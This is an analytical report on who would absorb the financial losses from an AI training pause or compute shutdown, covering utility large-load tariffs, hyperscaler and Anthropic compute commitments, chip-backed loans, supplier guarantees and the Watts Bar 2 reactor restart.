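A tariff is the regulator-approved document that sets a utility's prices and conditions. For about 20 years, data centers bought power on the same industrial tariffs as factories and steel mills. As Latitude Media explains, those tariffs assumed that customers had invested too much in a site to leave, but a data center operator can move its computing work elsewhere. Large-load tariffs try to correct this with four main terms.

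The minimum bill makes the customer pay for most of its reserved capacity even if that capacity goes unused. A customer that contracts for 100 megawatts with an 85 percent minimum owes demand charges on at least 85 megawatts, even with every chip switched off. This obligation lasts for the length of the contract, which usually includes a few years at the start for the data center to reach full size.

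Collateral is cash, a bank's letter of credit or another guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer stops paying. The exit fee is what the customer owes for leaving before the contract ends. A large exit fee offers little protection if the customer goes bankrupt and has posted no collateral.

| Tariff | Minimum bill | Contract length | Collateral | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 85 percent of contracted demand | 8 years after a build-up of up to 4 | Half of all minimum charges, with relief for strong, cash-rich companies | Possible for a fee, five years after the build-up |
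| Indiana Michigan Power | 90 percent | 12 years after a build-up of up to 5 | 24 months of expected non-fuel bills, with exemptions for strong companies | 36 months of minimum charges |
| Dominion GS-5, Virginia | 85 percent for lines, 60 percent for generation | 14 years, including a build-up of up to 4 | $1.5 million per megawatt, less up to 70 percent for good credit | All minimum charges left in the contract |
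| Evergy, Kansas | 80 percent | 12 years after a build-up of up to 5 | Two years of minimum bills | Not listed here |
| Pennsylvania model, proposed in 2025 | 80 percent | At least 5 years after a build-up of up to 5 | Full cost of connection and network upgrades | The larger of unpaid upgrade costs and remaining minimum charges |

The terms for the first three come mainly from the New Mexico survey. Those for Kansas and Pennsylvania come from *In the Dark* (Glaser Schoff, Havumaki and Whited, 2026), a study by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics. Dominion's contract terms apply only to customers who sign up from January 2027, so they exclude much of Virginia's existing data center fleet, the largest in the world.

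Glaser Schoff and colleagues report that 19 states had approved at least one large-load tariff by March 2026 and that nine more were considering one. Latitude Media reviewed 25 utilities' tariffs in those 19 states, 18 of them from the last two years. The average minimum was 79 percent, which Latitude Media considers stronger than any comparable protection for industrial power on record. It found much less progress on flexibility. Cutting use on the 15 busiest days of the year could free 6 to 17 percent of the system's capacity, but the tariffs do little to bring this about. More flexible data centers would need fewer new plants, so a pause would strand fewer of them.

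The best sign that these terms matter comes from Ohio. Data centers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30,000 megawatts, but after the utility began to demand contracts and financial guarantees, developers signed for only 5,642 megawatts. A utility that had built enough to meet every request could have stranded a great deal of equipment, even without a pause.

### What E3 found about Dominion's tariff

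Bertolacini and colleagues modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center under Dominion's GS-5 tariff. In their base case, the data center would pay $836 million in present value over the life of the assets and cost $799 million to serve, a net benefit of $37 million for the system. The benefit rose to $166 million with cheaper power sources and became a net cost of $92 million with more expensive ones.

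They then assumed that Dominion built the plant and lines but the data center never opened. The net cost to the system was $415 million under the previous tariff. Under GS-5 it was $57 million, 86 percent less, because the customer would owe minimum charges for the full 14 years. Spread across Dominion's sales, the remaining cost would add $0.000042 per kilowatt-hour, or about 50 cents a year for a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours.

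CloudHQ, a data center developer, funded the study and reviewed it before publication. The model also considers only one failure at a time, which is a larger problem for judging a pause. Bertolacini and colleagues call their worst case highly unlikely because the utility could find another large user or sell the spare capacity in the regional power market. In a compute shutdown, other large users would be leaving too, and the market would already have plenty of spare capacity. If 100 such data centers failed and the cost per site stayed the same, the household would pay about $50 a year.

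The result also depends on the customer paying the exit fee. If the customer went bankrupt, Dominion could count on only the collateral, which for 100 megawatts ranges from $45 million to $150 million depending on the customer's credit. The remaining cost would then be several times the $57 million in the model.

### Mississippi: customers who pay before the plants run

Entergy is building three gas plants and two solar facilities in Mississippi for about $3.9 billion, largely in connection with data centers for Amazon and others. That cost equals 84 percent of the value of the assets on which its Mississippi subsidiary currently earns a return.

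A 2024 Mississippi law lets Entergy sign confidential contracts with data centers without the state utility commission's approval, and the commission cannot later change how those contracts divide the costs. Entergy can also charge customers for the new power plants during construction, outside the usual 4 percent limit on annual rate increases. Glaser Schoff and colleagues estimate that customers had paid about $38 million by March 2026 and will have paid $74 million by the end of the year. None of the plants is due to open before late 2027, so a compute shutdown in early 2027 would leave customers paying for plants that had not yet run.

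Earthjustice and another environmental group commissioned the Synapse study. Its $38 million estimate counts what customers paid toward the projects but doesn't subtract what data centers may have contributed, because that amount is secret. A commission order confirms that at least one large customer has contributed. Entergy says the data centers will cover their own costs and help pay for the rest of the grid. Its president in Mississippi has also claimed that collecting money during construction saves customers about $400 million in financing costs. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of a net loss to customers, but the secrecy also prevents Entergy from showing a net gain.

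### Louisiana: ten gas plants for one data center

Louisiana shows more clearly how the risks are divided. The Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025) approved Entergy's first three plants for Meta's Hyperion data center by four votes to one in August 2025. The plants total 2,262 megawatts and were estimated to cost $3.2 billion. Meta's subsidiary signed a 15-year contract with a minimum bill that covers the full cost of the plants during those years, including overruns.

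Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, pointed out that a plant costs customers most in its early years, because the utility earns a return on the part of its investment it has not yet recovered. Meta would therefore pay during the more expensive first half of a 30-year recovery period, and other customers would take over when the plant's annual cost was lower.

Electricity customers have less protection if Meta leaves early. Its parent company guarantees a termination fee, which Sisung described as reimbursing the originally projected cost of the generators. S&P Global reported that the fee doesn't cover the full cost of the project because the staff and Entergy could not get Meta to agree to that. Arbaje reports that the estimated capital cost rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May 2026. Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval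 for seven more*, also reported that one of the plants had exceeded its budget. If the fee stays at the original projection, it won't cover the increase.

Other customers also share costs that the minimum bill does not cover. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What's Next After Louisiana's Gas Plant Approval for Meta Data Center* lists a $550 million transmission line that Entergy acknowledges it would not need without Meta, plus a share of fuel and operating costs.

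Entergy now wants seven more plants for the same data center. Together, the ten plants would increase the capacity of Louisiana's grid by more than 30 percent (Fortune, 2026). Entergy says Meta will pay the full cost of serving it, and that its two agreements with Meta will bring other customers about $2.65 billion in benefits (Shreveport-Bossier Journal, *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement*, 2026).

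Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the plan before the commission, argues that Entergy's other customers could have to pay part of the cost. The new contract would run for 20 years, but Entergy would recover the cost of three of the plants over 32 years. About a quarter of the spending on plants and batteries, or $3.4 billion, would still be unpaid when the contract ended. If Meta left sooner, Entergy could ask to keep the plants as "retained generators" and charge its other customers for the remaining cost. It would have a reason to, because it could keep earning a return of about 9.7 percent on them.

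Entergy's own forecast leaves little margin for error. The company expects the expansion to bring in $30.4 billion over 20 years against costs of $28.5 billion. If Meta didn't renew, the benefit would shrink from $1.9 billion to $991 million, and a 3.5 percent rise in costs would then eliminate what remained.

The $3.4 billion is an unpaid balance, and customers would lose all of it only if the plants were worthless. Unlike Shoreham, a 20-year-old gas plant can still sell electricity. But the critics are right that the contract ends before the plants are paid off, and an early exit would leave a larger balance. The commission plans to vote on December 16, 2026. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas plants* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the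 public.

### A customer that leaves after five years

An example with illustrative inputs shows how much depends on the wording of the exit fee. A utility spends $1 billion on a gas plant for one data center and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, with an 8 percent return on the unpaid balance. The data center signs a 15-year contract with an 85 percent minimum bill. It runs at full size for five years, pays all of the plant's fixed costs during that time, and then closes permanently.

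The yearly charge for the plant is:

Charge = $1 billion ÷ 30 + 8 percent × balance at the start of the year

This comes to $113 million in the first year and $100 million in the sixth. After five years the utility has recovered $167 million of its investment and has $833 million left to recover. The charges for the remaining ten years of the contract add up to $880 million, and 85 percent of that is $748 million. The $748 million is worth $511 million when discounted at 8 percent to the day the customer leaves.

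The last column of the table assumes that the utility has one million customers who share the unpaid balance equally, and that the plant earns nothing from anyone else.

| Exit fee | Customer pays | Left for others | Cost per remaining customer in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the company is bankrupt and posted no collateral | $0 | $833 million | $100 |
| 36 months of minimum charges | $248 million | $585 million | $70 |
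| All remaining minimum charges, discounted | $511 million | $322 million | $39 |
| All remaining minimum charges, undiscounted | $748 million | $85 million | $10 |
| The full unpaid balance | $833 million | $0 | $0 |

Even if the data center had stayed for the full 15-year contract, half of the plant's cost, $500 million, would have remained unpaid. Glaser Schoff and colleagues recommend tying the minimum contract length to the economic life of the assets and setting the exit fee at the present value of the unrecovered costs. That would remove most of this problem but make contracts less attractive to companies whose chips last only a few years.

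The plant could also earn money after the data center closed. To spare other customers any loss, it would need to earn about $30 million a year after fuel and upkeep costs for the next 25 years with the discounted fee, or about $55 million a year with the 36-month fee.

A temporary pause costs other customers much less. If the data center switched off for its sixth year and then came back, the minimum bill would still require it to pay $85 million of that year's $100 million charge, and other customers would cover the remaining $15 million. The company that paused would be paying for electricity capacity it wasn't using, on top of the capital charge on its chips.

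If a government order barred a company from running its chips, the company could argue that it no longer owed the minimum charge, because contracts sometimes excuse a party that the law prevents from carrying them out. A Maryland bill that failed in 2025 would have required customers to pay minimum charges even while their service was suspended. Other states may need similar wording if they want their large-load tariffs to remain enforceable during a compute shutdown.

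### Who else would use the sites

The exit fee matters less if someone else wants the power. A data center site with a working power supply shares some features with the fiber networks that found new users, but also with the Shoreham nuclear plant, which found none.

Like the fiber, the power plants have other uses. They can supply homes and factories or replace older plants. According to federal figures that Bertolacini and colleagues cite, owners planned to retire nearly 11 gigawatts of American generating capacity in 2026, more than half of it coal-fired. Electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories are also adding demand. But a plant has to be near the demand or have lines that can carry its electricity there. Louisiana would struggle to absorb ten large plants at once if their only intended customer left.

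A substation or line built for a single rural campus is closer to Shoreham, since it has little value if nobody nearby needs that much power. The building falls in between. It has far more electrical and cooling equipment than an office or warehouse could use, but another computing company might want it very much. Latitude Media reports that queues to connect to the grid have tripled in two years, so a site that already has power can save a new tenant a long wait.

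Reuse is likely if a single developer pauses training. In either kind of training pause, many owners would not need a new tenant, because their chips could switch to inference.

Sites with a power supply are valuable today because power is scarce, and that scarcity comes mainly from data centers. Latitude Media attributes to them 94 percent of the forecast growth in peak demand at PJM, the largest American grid operator. In a compute shutdown, most of the customers waiting for power would disappear, and utilities would have to wait for ordinary demand to use the spare capacity, much as fiber owners waited for internet traffic.

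### Why chips come with no right of recovery

A utility can charge its customers for a useless plant because of the duties that come with its monopoly. The owner of AI chips has neither the duties nor the monopoly. It can choose its customers and set its own prices, but those customers can go to a rival if it raises prices to cover a loss. A commission therefore has no captive group of AI users that it could make pay the cost.

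A company with idle chips has less protection than LILCO had because it has no comparable claim on its customers. It has only what the chips can earn or sell for and its other funds.

If a compute shutdown permanently closed a 200-megawatt data center campus a year after it opened, most of the loss would fall on the data center's owners and tenants rather than on electricity customers. If the chips last four years, about $7.3 billion of the original cost would remain unrecovered, counting the utility's assets and ignoring salvage value. The owners and tenants would account for $6.7 billion of that. Electricity customers could lose at most about $0.6 billion, or 8 percent, and only about $0.2 billion if an exit fee covered three-fifths of the utility's unrecovered balance.

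Customers could be much more exposed where regulators have asked less of developers. S&P Global reports that most states, including those in the Southeast that Entergy serves, have not yet established effective safeguards to make developers pay for the new supply. Households there may have to help pay for the gas plants that powered Meta's or Amazon's chips, even though they have no stake in the chips themselves.

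## Who absorbs the loss among technology companies, lenders and chip suppliers

If a compute shutdown closed a typical data center campus, its owners, tenants and financiers would bear at least 92 percent of the loss. Their contracts would determine how they split it. The company that uses a chip often rents it from another company, which borrowed money to buy it, sometimes with a chip manufacturer's guarantee. The user bears the cost while it keeps paying rent. Once it stops paying, the cost passes to the chip's owner, and then to the owner's lenders or guarantor.

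### What the hyperscalers have promised to spend

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised about $3.2 trillion in future payments, according to a Bloomberg count that 凤凰网 summarized. Of that, $1.3 trillion was for leases and $1.9 trillion was for equipment, energy and other purchases. Alphabet alone had promised more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had promised more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data center leases that had not yet started and that run for up to 30 years.

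The count is only a rough guide to AI spending. It includes some of Meta's consumer gadgets and the fees Alphabet and Amazon pay to license content, and it leaves out existing debts and leases already in force.

A Wall Street Journal analysis found a similar total, about $3 trillion in commitments, for nine companies, adding Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and SpaceX to Bloomberg's five. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the analysis, explains that these commitments are off the balance sheet because accounting rules don't yet count them as debt, usually because a lease has not begun or a supplier has not delivered. The total is about five times what the nine companies invested in the past year and about three times their existing lease liabilities and long-term debt.

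Spending on AI compute has pushed free cash flow, the money left from operations after paying for buildings and equipment, below zero at Alphabet and Meta. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company does not expect it to recover until 2028. In the meantime, Oracle plans to have suppliers finance some of its equipment and customers pay in advance, which would shift part of its risk to them.

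### How the hyperscalers compare with the companies that failed

| Company | What it had spent or owed | Other income | Who paid, or would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILCO, 1980s | $5.6 billion spent on Shoreham | Monopoly electricity sales | Mostly customers, partly stockholders |
| Washington Public Power Supply System, 1983 | $2.25 billion of bonds for two cancelled reactors | None available to repay these bonds | Bondholders |
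| Global Crossing, 2002 | $12.4 billion in debts | Little outside telecommunications | Creditors and stockholders |
| Five hyperscalers, 2026 | About $3.2 trillion in future payments, plus existing debt | Advertising, software, online retail and ordinary cloud services | Shareholders first |

In dollars, the hyperscalers' position looks far worse, but most of the $3.2 trillion is for things they have not yet received. Global Crossing had already laid its cables when its revenue fell short, so cutting construction could not recover the money. Alphabet's cash flow is negative because it is buying so much equipment, and it would have plenty of cash again if it stopped.

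How quickly a hyperscaler could stop spending depends on how much it has already agreed to buy. The five companies' capital spending should pass $800 billion in 2026, more than twice the $350 billion in cash and liquid assets that Ramzanali counted. Their $3.2 trillion in commitments equals about four years of spending at that pace, although some of the payments stretch over decades. A pause would therefore save the hyperscalers much less in its first years than their capital budgets suggest.

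Some promises could also be larger than the companies' accounts imply. Meta plans to rent its Hyperion data center in Louisiana from 2029 for an initial four years, with options to extend to 20. It has disclosed $12.3 billion of rent for those four years. But 金融界 reports that Meta must also compensate the project's bondholders for losses if it leaves before the 20 years are up. Meta considers that unlikely and has recorded no liability for it, but a permanent compute shutdown would make Meta pay.

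### How concentrated ownership helps and harms

The bondholders benefit from having Meta as the tenant, because a company with billions of users and a large advertising business can pay for an idle building for years. By contrast, the owners of the 19 American fiber networks mostly had one business, and almost all of them failed together when prices in that business fell.

Having few owners also makes a pause easier to organize. A government could negotiate with the half-dozen companies that own most of the chips to set a schedule for moving the chips to other work, which was impossible with 19 fiber companies and thousands of creditors.

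The drawback is that one shock reaches all these companies at once, often by several routes. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that some of the companies that sell computing to Anthropic are also its shareholders and lenders. Google, the clearest case, rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and has agreed to put in more money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of that funding to revenue targets. If a pause cut Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic could lose the funding just when it needed help paying for computing. Google would save that money, but its shares in Anthropic would lose value and Anthropic would become a less reliable customer.

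The same few companies also have a strong reason to lobby against a pause. A Long Island household had only a few hundred dollars a year at stake in Shoreham, while Alphabet and Meta each have hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts that a long halt would make less useful. They can afford to spend years fighting a proposed law, and a government that depends on their investment for economic growth may listen.

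Large commitments don't make a company oppose every kind of pause, however, because a developer loses less of its lead if its rivals have to stop too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will carry out the rest of its plan to pace AI development only if the whole industry does the same. Contracts also give a developer a reason not to stop alone, because it would still have to pay its suppliers.

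### What Anthropic would still have to pay

Anthropic's filings for its share sale give the most detailed public account of what an AI developer owes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 2, 2026, the company put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

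The firmest commitment is $276.2 billion in minimum payments to three cloud companies under take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The terms in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
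| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaks the contract, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. Other deals are firm too. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in the original October filing and finds that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of that value, or about $441 billion. The SpaceX agreement is unusually easy to leave because it has a 90-day notice period.

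Anthropic has few buildings or chips of its own to lose. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the company's small capital spending in the first half of 2026 with the leases it had signed but not yet started. Other companies own the assets and can borrow to build them because Anthropic has promised to pay. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some chips and install them in data centers that others run, so it will own somewhat more of the assets.

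Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers more than 80 times what its customers have committed to pay it. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract that it had yet to deliver. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

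Revenue growth has hidden this mismatch so far. Anthropic's spending on computing fell from about 200 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later, mainly because revenue grew faster than the costs it had agreed to in advance. If a pause halted that growth, the company would still owe those fixed costs without growing revenue to help cover them.

The table gives a rough estimate of how long Anthropic could keep paying. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In the third quarter, its costs other than computing ran at about $23 billion a year, excluding a large non-cash charge for matching donations. After the first 12 months, its commitments through 2030 average at least $117 billion a year. The estimate is based on the assumptions that Anthropic pays all of these commitments, gets nothing for unused capacity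 and cannot borrow.

| Revenue during the pause | Shortfall in the first year | How long the cash would last |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the third quarter, $68 billion a year | $26 billion | About 2.5 years |
| Half of that | $59 billion | About 1.7 years |
| None | $93 billion | About 1.3 years |

The money Anthropic raised in its November share sale would lengthen all three periods. Even so, the company appears able to afford a pause of a few months but not several years, unless revenue keeps growing or suppliers agree to new terms. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a growth forecast near the tenth percentile, which it expects to beat nine times out of ten. That is sensible protection against weak demand, but a long pause could leave the company worse off than a tenth-percentile result in an ordinary year.

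### A pause by choice and a pause ordered by law

A company that decides to pause normally has to keep paying for everything it has ordered. The ways out that Sean lists for Amazon and Microsoft all depend on a failure by the supplier, so Anthropic could not use them if it chose to stop training. At $70.7 billion a year, about $8 billion falls due in six weeks, the length of the training delay Anthropic announced in November. That delay cost much less only because the chips could be used for other work.

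A voluntary agreement among several developers to stop training would also leave all their computing contracts in force, even if governments endorsed it.

A government order could change who absorbs the loss. American contract law sometimes excuses a party when a government order makes it impracticable to do what it promised, or when an unexpected event destroys the main purpose of the contract. Many contracts also contain a force majeure clause, which excuses delays or failures caused by listed events beyond the parties' control. These events often include government orders, but many clauses still require a party to make its payments.

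A ban that covered only training would probably not excuse Anthropic from much of its contract with Google. Google could still supply working chips, and Anthropic could still use them to serve customers, so the contract would keep much of its purpose. Anthropic's case would be stronger for a cluster it had rented specifically for training and could not use for anything else. A court might also ask whether the ban was unexpected, since Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for AI companies to slow down together.

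Under a compute shutdown, the supplier could not legally provide working chips. A customer would then have a much stronger argument that it owed nothing, and under the Microsoft contract it could try to cancel the blocks of capacity that Microsoft had not delivered. Much would depend on the exact wording, because equipment leases that support a loan often require the tenant to pay rent whatever happens, at the lenders' insistence.

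Even a contract of that kind can fail. A court released the utilities from their promises to pay for the two cancelled Washington reactors, which moved the loss from electricity customers to bondholders without reducing it. If a court excused Anthropic from its rent, the loss would likewise move to Google, Amazon and the owners of its leased data centers.

This gives developers a reason to prefer a law to a voluntary pledge, and chip owners a reason to prefer the pledge. Several of the biggest companies are both, so it is hard to predict which they would support.

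### A chip-backed loan, step by step

Lenders finance many rented chips. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, took out two loans in 2026 that divide the risk quite differently. Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026) compares their terms.

Such a loan usually works as follows:

1. CoreWeave signs a contract to provide a customer with computing for several years.
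2. A company that CoreWeave controls borrows against that contract. The lenders agree to a maximum sum, and the borrower draws the money over time as it installs the equipment.
3. The customer starts to pay. The borrower uses the money to run the chips, pay interest and gradually repay the loan.
4. If the payments stop, the lenders can claim the collateral, which may include the chips, the customer contract and the lease on the data center.
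5. If the collateral isn't worth enough, the lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself, but only as far as the loan allows.

The March loan, of up to $8.5 billion, runs to March 2032. The lenders have only a limited claim on the parent company, which guarantees that the equipment will be installed and working but doesn't guarantee the whole debt. If the customer later fails to pay and the collateral doesn't cover the debt, the lenders bear most of the shortfall.

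The August loan is smaller, at $2.6 billion, and CoreWeave guarantees all of it. It lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only about three. In the loan's final two years, CoreWeave has to renew the contracts or find other customers, and the guarantee protects the lenders if it can't. Interest is 5.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate.

To see why those last two years matter, suppose lenders advance $80 for every $100 of equipment, and CoreWeave repays them evenly over five years. When the three-year contracts end, it still owes $32. Chips with a four-year life are then worth $25, $7 less than the debt, while chips with a six-year life are worth $50, which more than covers it. But if an industry-wide training pause cut the chips' earnings to about 49 percent of normal, even the six-year chips would be worth only about $25.

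CoreWeave guaranteed the August loan, so it would have to cover the shortfall from its other income. That gives lenders real protection if one customer goes bankrupt. In an industry-wide pause, when lenders would need the guarantee most, CoreWeave's other chips would also be earning less, so it would have less income to cover the shortfall.

### What lenders think the chips are worth

Lenders can't easily check the value of their collateral. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan from 2025 to xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take over its Colossus data center and rent it out until they recover their money, though McNulty doubts they would want to.

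A big cluster needs constant repair. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, and faulty chips or chip memory caused more than half of them. McNulty estimates from that record that about 50 chips a day would fail in a cluster of 200,000. The staff who know which racks overheat and which cooling loops leak may leave when the company gets into trouble, and most of what they know isn't written down. Airliners are easier to value because they have standard maintenance records, certified appraisers and a resale market that dates from the 1970s.

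McNulty sells a newsletter on the subject and may exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 suggests that a new user can put a troubled cluster to use. But SpaceX still ran the cluster, and a lender that had seized the chips might not have a comparable operator.

Judging by interest rates, lenders seem to have grown less worried for a while. McNulty reports that the xAI loan carried a rate of up to 12.5 percent, and that the rate on CoreWeave's chip-backed loans fell from about 8.5 percentage points above the benchmark to 5.5 points above it in August 2026. CoreWeave's full guarantee may partly explain the lower rate.

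### Nvidia's plan to finance its own customers

Nvidia wants lenders to treat chips as ordinary collateral. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to fail?* (2026) stresses that this amount is a target to be raised from outside investors over time, and that the parties had not completed final agreements.

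Nvidia said that in some deals it would guarantee at most 25 percent of the chips' residual value, which is what they are worth when the financing ends. Many lenders wanted more. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Gulf Times, reports that bankers and fund managers doubted Nvidia's claim that its most specialized chips could earn money for a decade. Three banking sources thought Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal or find customers with strong credit to back the debt. Nvidia replied that its chips were "productive, durable and fungible" and that its partners assess each deal independently.

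The lenders' caution is reassuring about their own exposure, but if they insist on guarantees, more of the loss from a pause would return to Nvidia. If Nvidia guaranteed a quarter of the full $500 billion, it could owe up to $125 billion. It had about $80.5 billion in cash and short-term investments in April 2026, and a pause would cut its chip sales just as lenders called on the guarantees.

Nvidia already takes some of this risk. *Nvidia's Next Move?* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a program in which Nvidia promises a neocloud a minimum income. If the neocloud can't rent out all its chips, Nvidia rents the remainder itself, and in return it gets a share of any revenue above the minimum. The arrangement lets neoclouds serve smaller customers who want shorter contracts. If the whole industry paused training, Nvidia could have to rent back chips it had sold, even though it would have no more use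 for them than anyone else.

Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, has similar exposure to one customer. Rijo reports that Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, with 9 percent interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic used the full amount, a year's interest would add about $3.8 billion. In June, Apollo and Blackstone were also raising about $36 billion for a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported that Broadcom would support the chips' residual value for the senior lenders, who hold most of the debt and get paid first. Nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed. If it went ahead on those terms, a failure by Anthropic would cost Broadcom money as both a lender and a guarantor.

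These links are why SiliconANGLE analyst Dave Vellante thinks Nvidia may be making the AI buildout "too interconnected to fail quietly". The fiber boom had less protection, and when orders collapsed, Global Crossing's cable-laying business lost 88 percent of its installation revenue in two years. Chip suppliers have many more signed orders to protect them at first. But a supplier that has guaranteed its customers' debts can lose money on chips it has already sold as well as on chips it can no longer sell.

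### Who pays first and who pays last

Financiers use the term "waterfall" for the order in which investors absorb a loss. One example is the financing of the separate company that buys chips for Colossus 2. According to McNulty, investors put in about $7.5 billion, lenders put in $12.5 billion, and the company leases the chips to xAI for five years.

Suppose a pause begins one year after the purchase and lasts for the rest of the chips' lives. With a four-year life, $20 billion of chips would be worth $15 billion by then. If the company repays its debt evenly over the lease, it still owes $10 billion, so the investors' share is worth $5 billion. Suppose also that the tenant stops paying and that a supplier has guaranteed the lenders' losses up to $5 billion, a quarter of the original price. The guarantee is hypothetical, loosely based on Nvidia's plan. The chips' earnings during the pause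 are based on the more pessimistic of the earlier rent estimates, 87 percent of normal if one developer pauses and 49 percent if all do.

| Type of pause | What the chips are still worth | Investors lose | Guarantor pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-developer training pause | $13 billion | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Industry-wide training pause | $7 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
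| Compute shutdown | $0 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Without the guarantee, the lenders would lose about $3 billion in an industry-wide training pause and all $10 billion in a shutdown. If the tenant kept paying its rent, the lenders would lose nothing, and the tenant's shareholders would bear the whole cost.

Across the industry, the likely order looks like this:

| Type of pause | Pays first | Pays next | Pays last |
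|---|---|---|---|
| Single-developer training pause, by choice | The developer's shareholders, who pay for capacity it can't fully use | Its suppliers and landlords, if it runs out of money | Lenders to those suppliers and landlords |
| Industry-wide training pause, by choice or by law | Shareholders of developers and hyperscalers, as rents fall | Shareholders of neoclouds, and chip suppliers through lost orders and guarantees | Lenders to neoclouds and chip-owning companies, junior lenders before senior ones |
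| Compute shutdown, by law | Shareholders of the companies that own the chips, where the order excuses their tenants from paying | Chip suppliers and other guarantors | Lenders, and electricity customers where exit fees fall short |

The order in which parties absorb losses applies within each chain of contracts, not across the industry. In an industry-wide training pause, a lender to a weak neocloud could lose everything while Microsoft's shareholders only earned less that year. Nothing obliges Microsoft to rescue the neocloud, and it might prefer to wait and buy its data center cheaply.

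In a compute shutdown, AI developers would lose their business whether or not a court excused them from their rent. If the court didn't excuse them, Anthropic's cash at the end of September would have paid its suppliers in full for a little over a year. After that, the suppliers would bear the losses, and taxpayers would pay only if a government chose to fund a rescue.

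## Restarting, lost revenue and the fall in market value

Shoreham never opened, and nobody finished the two cancelled Washington reactors whose bonds went into default. An AI pause would probably be temporary, so its cost would include restarting. A few utilities have experience of this, having gone back to reactors they had left half-built.

### Watts Bar 2, suspended in 1985 and running in 2016

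The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, began building two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee in 1973. It stopped work on both in 1985, after regulators found weaknesses in its nuclear program. It resumed work on the first in 1990 and finished it in 1996, but left the second for later. TVA's progress report *Watts Bar Nuclear Unit 2* (2012) described the unfinished reactor as "a valuable option" for the utility's customers.

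The option lost some of its value over the years. TVA had spent $1.7 billion and considered the reactor 80 percent complete when work stopped. It then removed pumps, motors and valves to use elsewhere, and a 2007 study judged the reactor only 60 percent complete. The study estimated that finishing it would take five years and cost $2.5 billion. Construction took eight years and cost $4.7 billion, according to EIA's *First new U.S. nuclear reactor in almost two decades* (2016), and the reactor first supplied the grid in June 2016.

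Some of that money went on aging or outdated equipment, including more than 27,000 condenser tubes. But TVA's review attributed the overrun mainly to poor planning and management, and the TVA inspector general's audit, *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Project Set-Up and Management Issues*, supports that conclusion. Planners had not fully inspected the reactor before estimating the cost. They had also used the restart of Browns Ferry 1 as a guide, which took five years and $1.8 billion and went only slightly over budget. Browns Ferry 1 had run before, so its restart was mostly maintenance, while Watts Bar 2 was a construction job in a cramped building. When TVA cut the workforce from 3,200 to about 2,100, output per worker more than doubled.

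New rules added relatively little to the cost of Watts Bar 2 late in the project. World Nuclear News' *Watts Bar 2 final completion cost approved* attributes $125 million in extra cost after TVA's revised estimate to regulatory orders and other items, many of them connected with the Fukushima accident.

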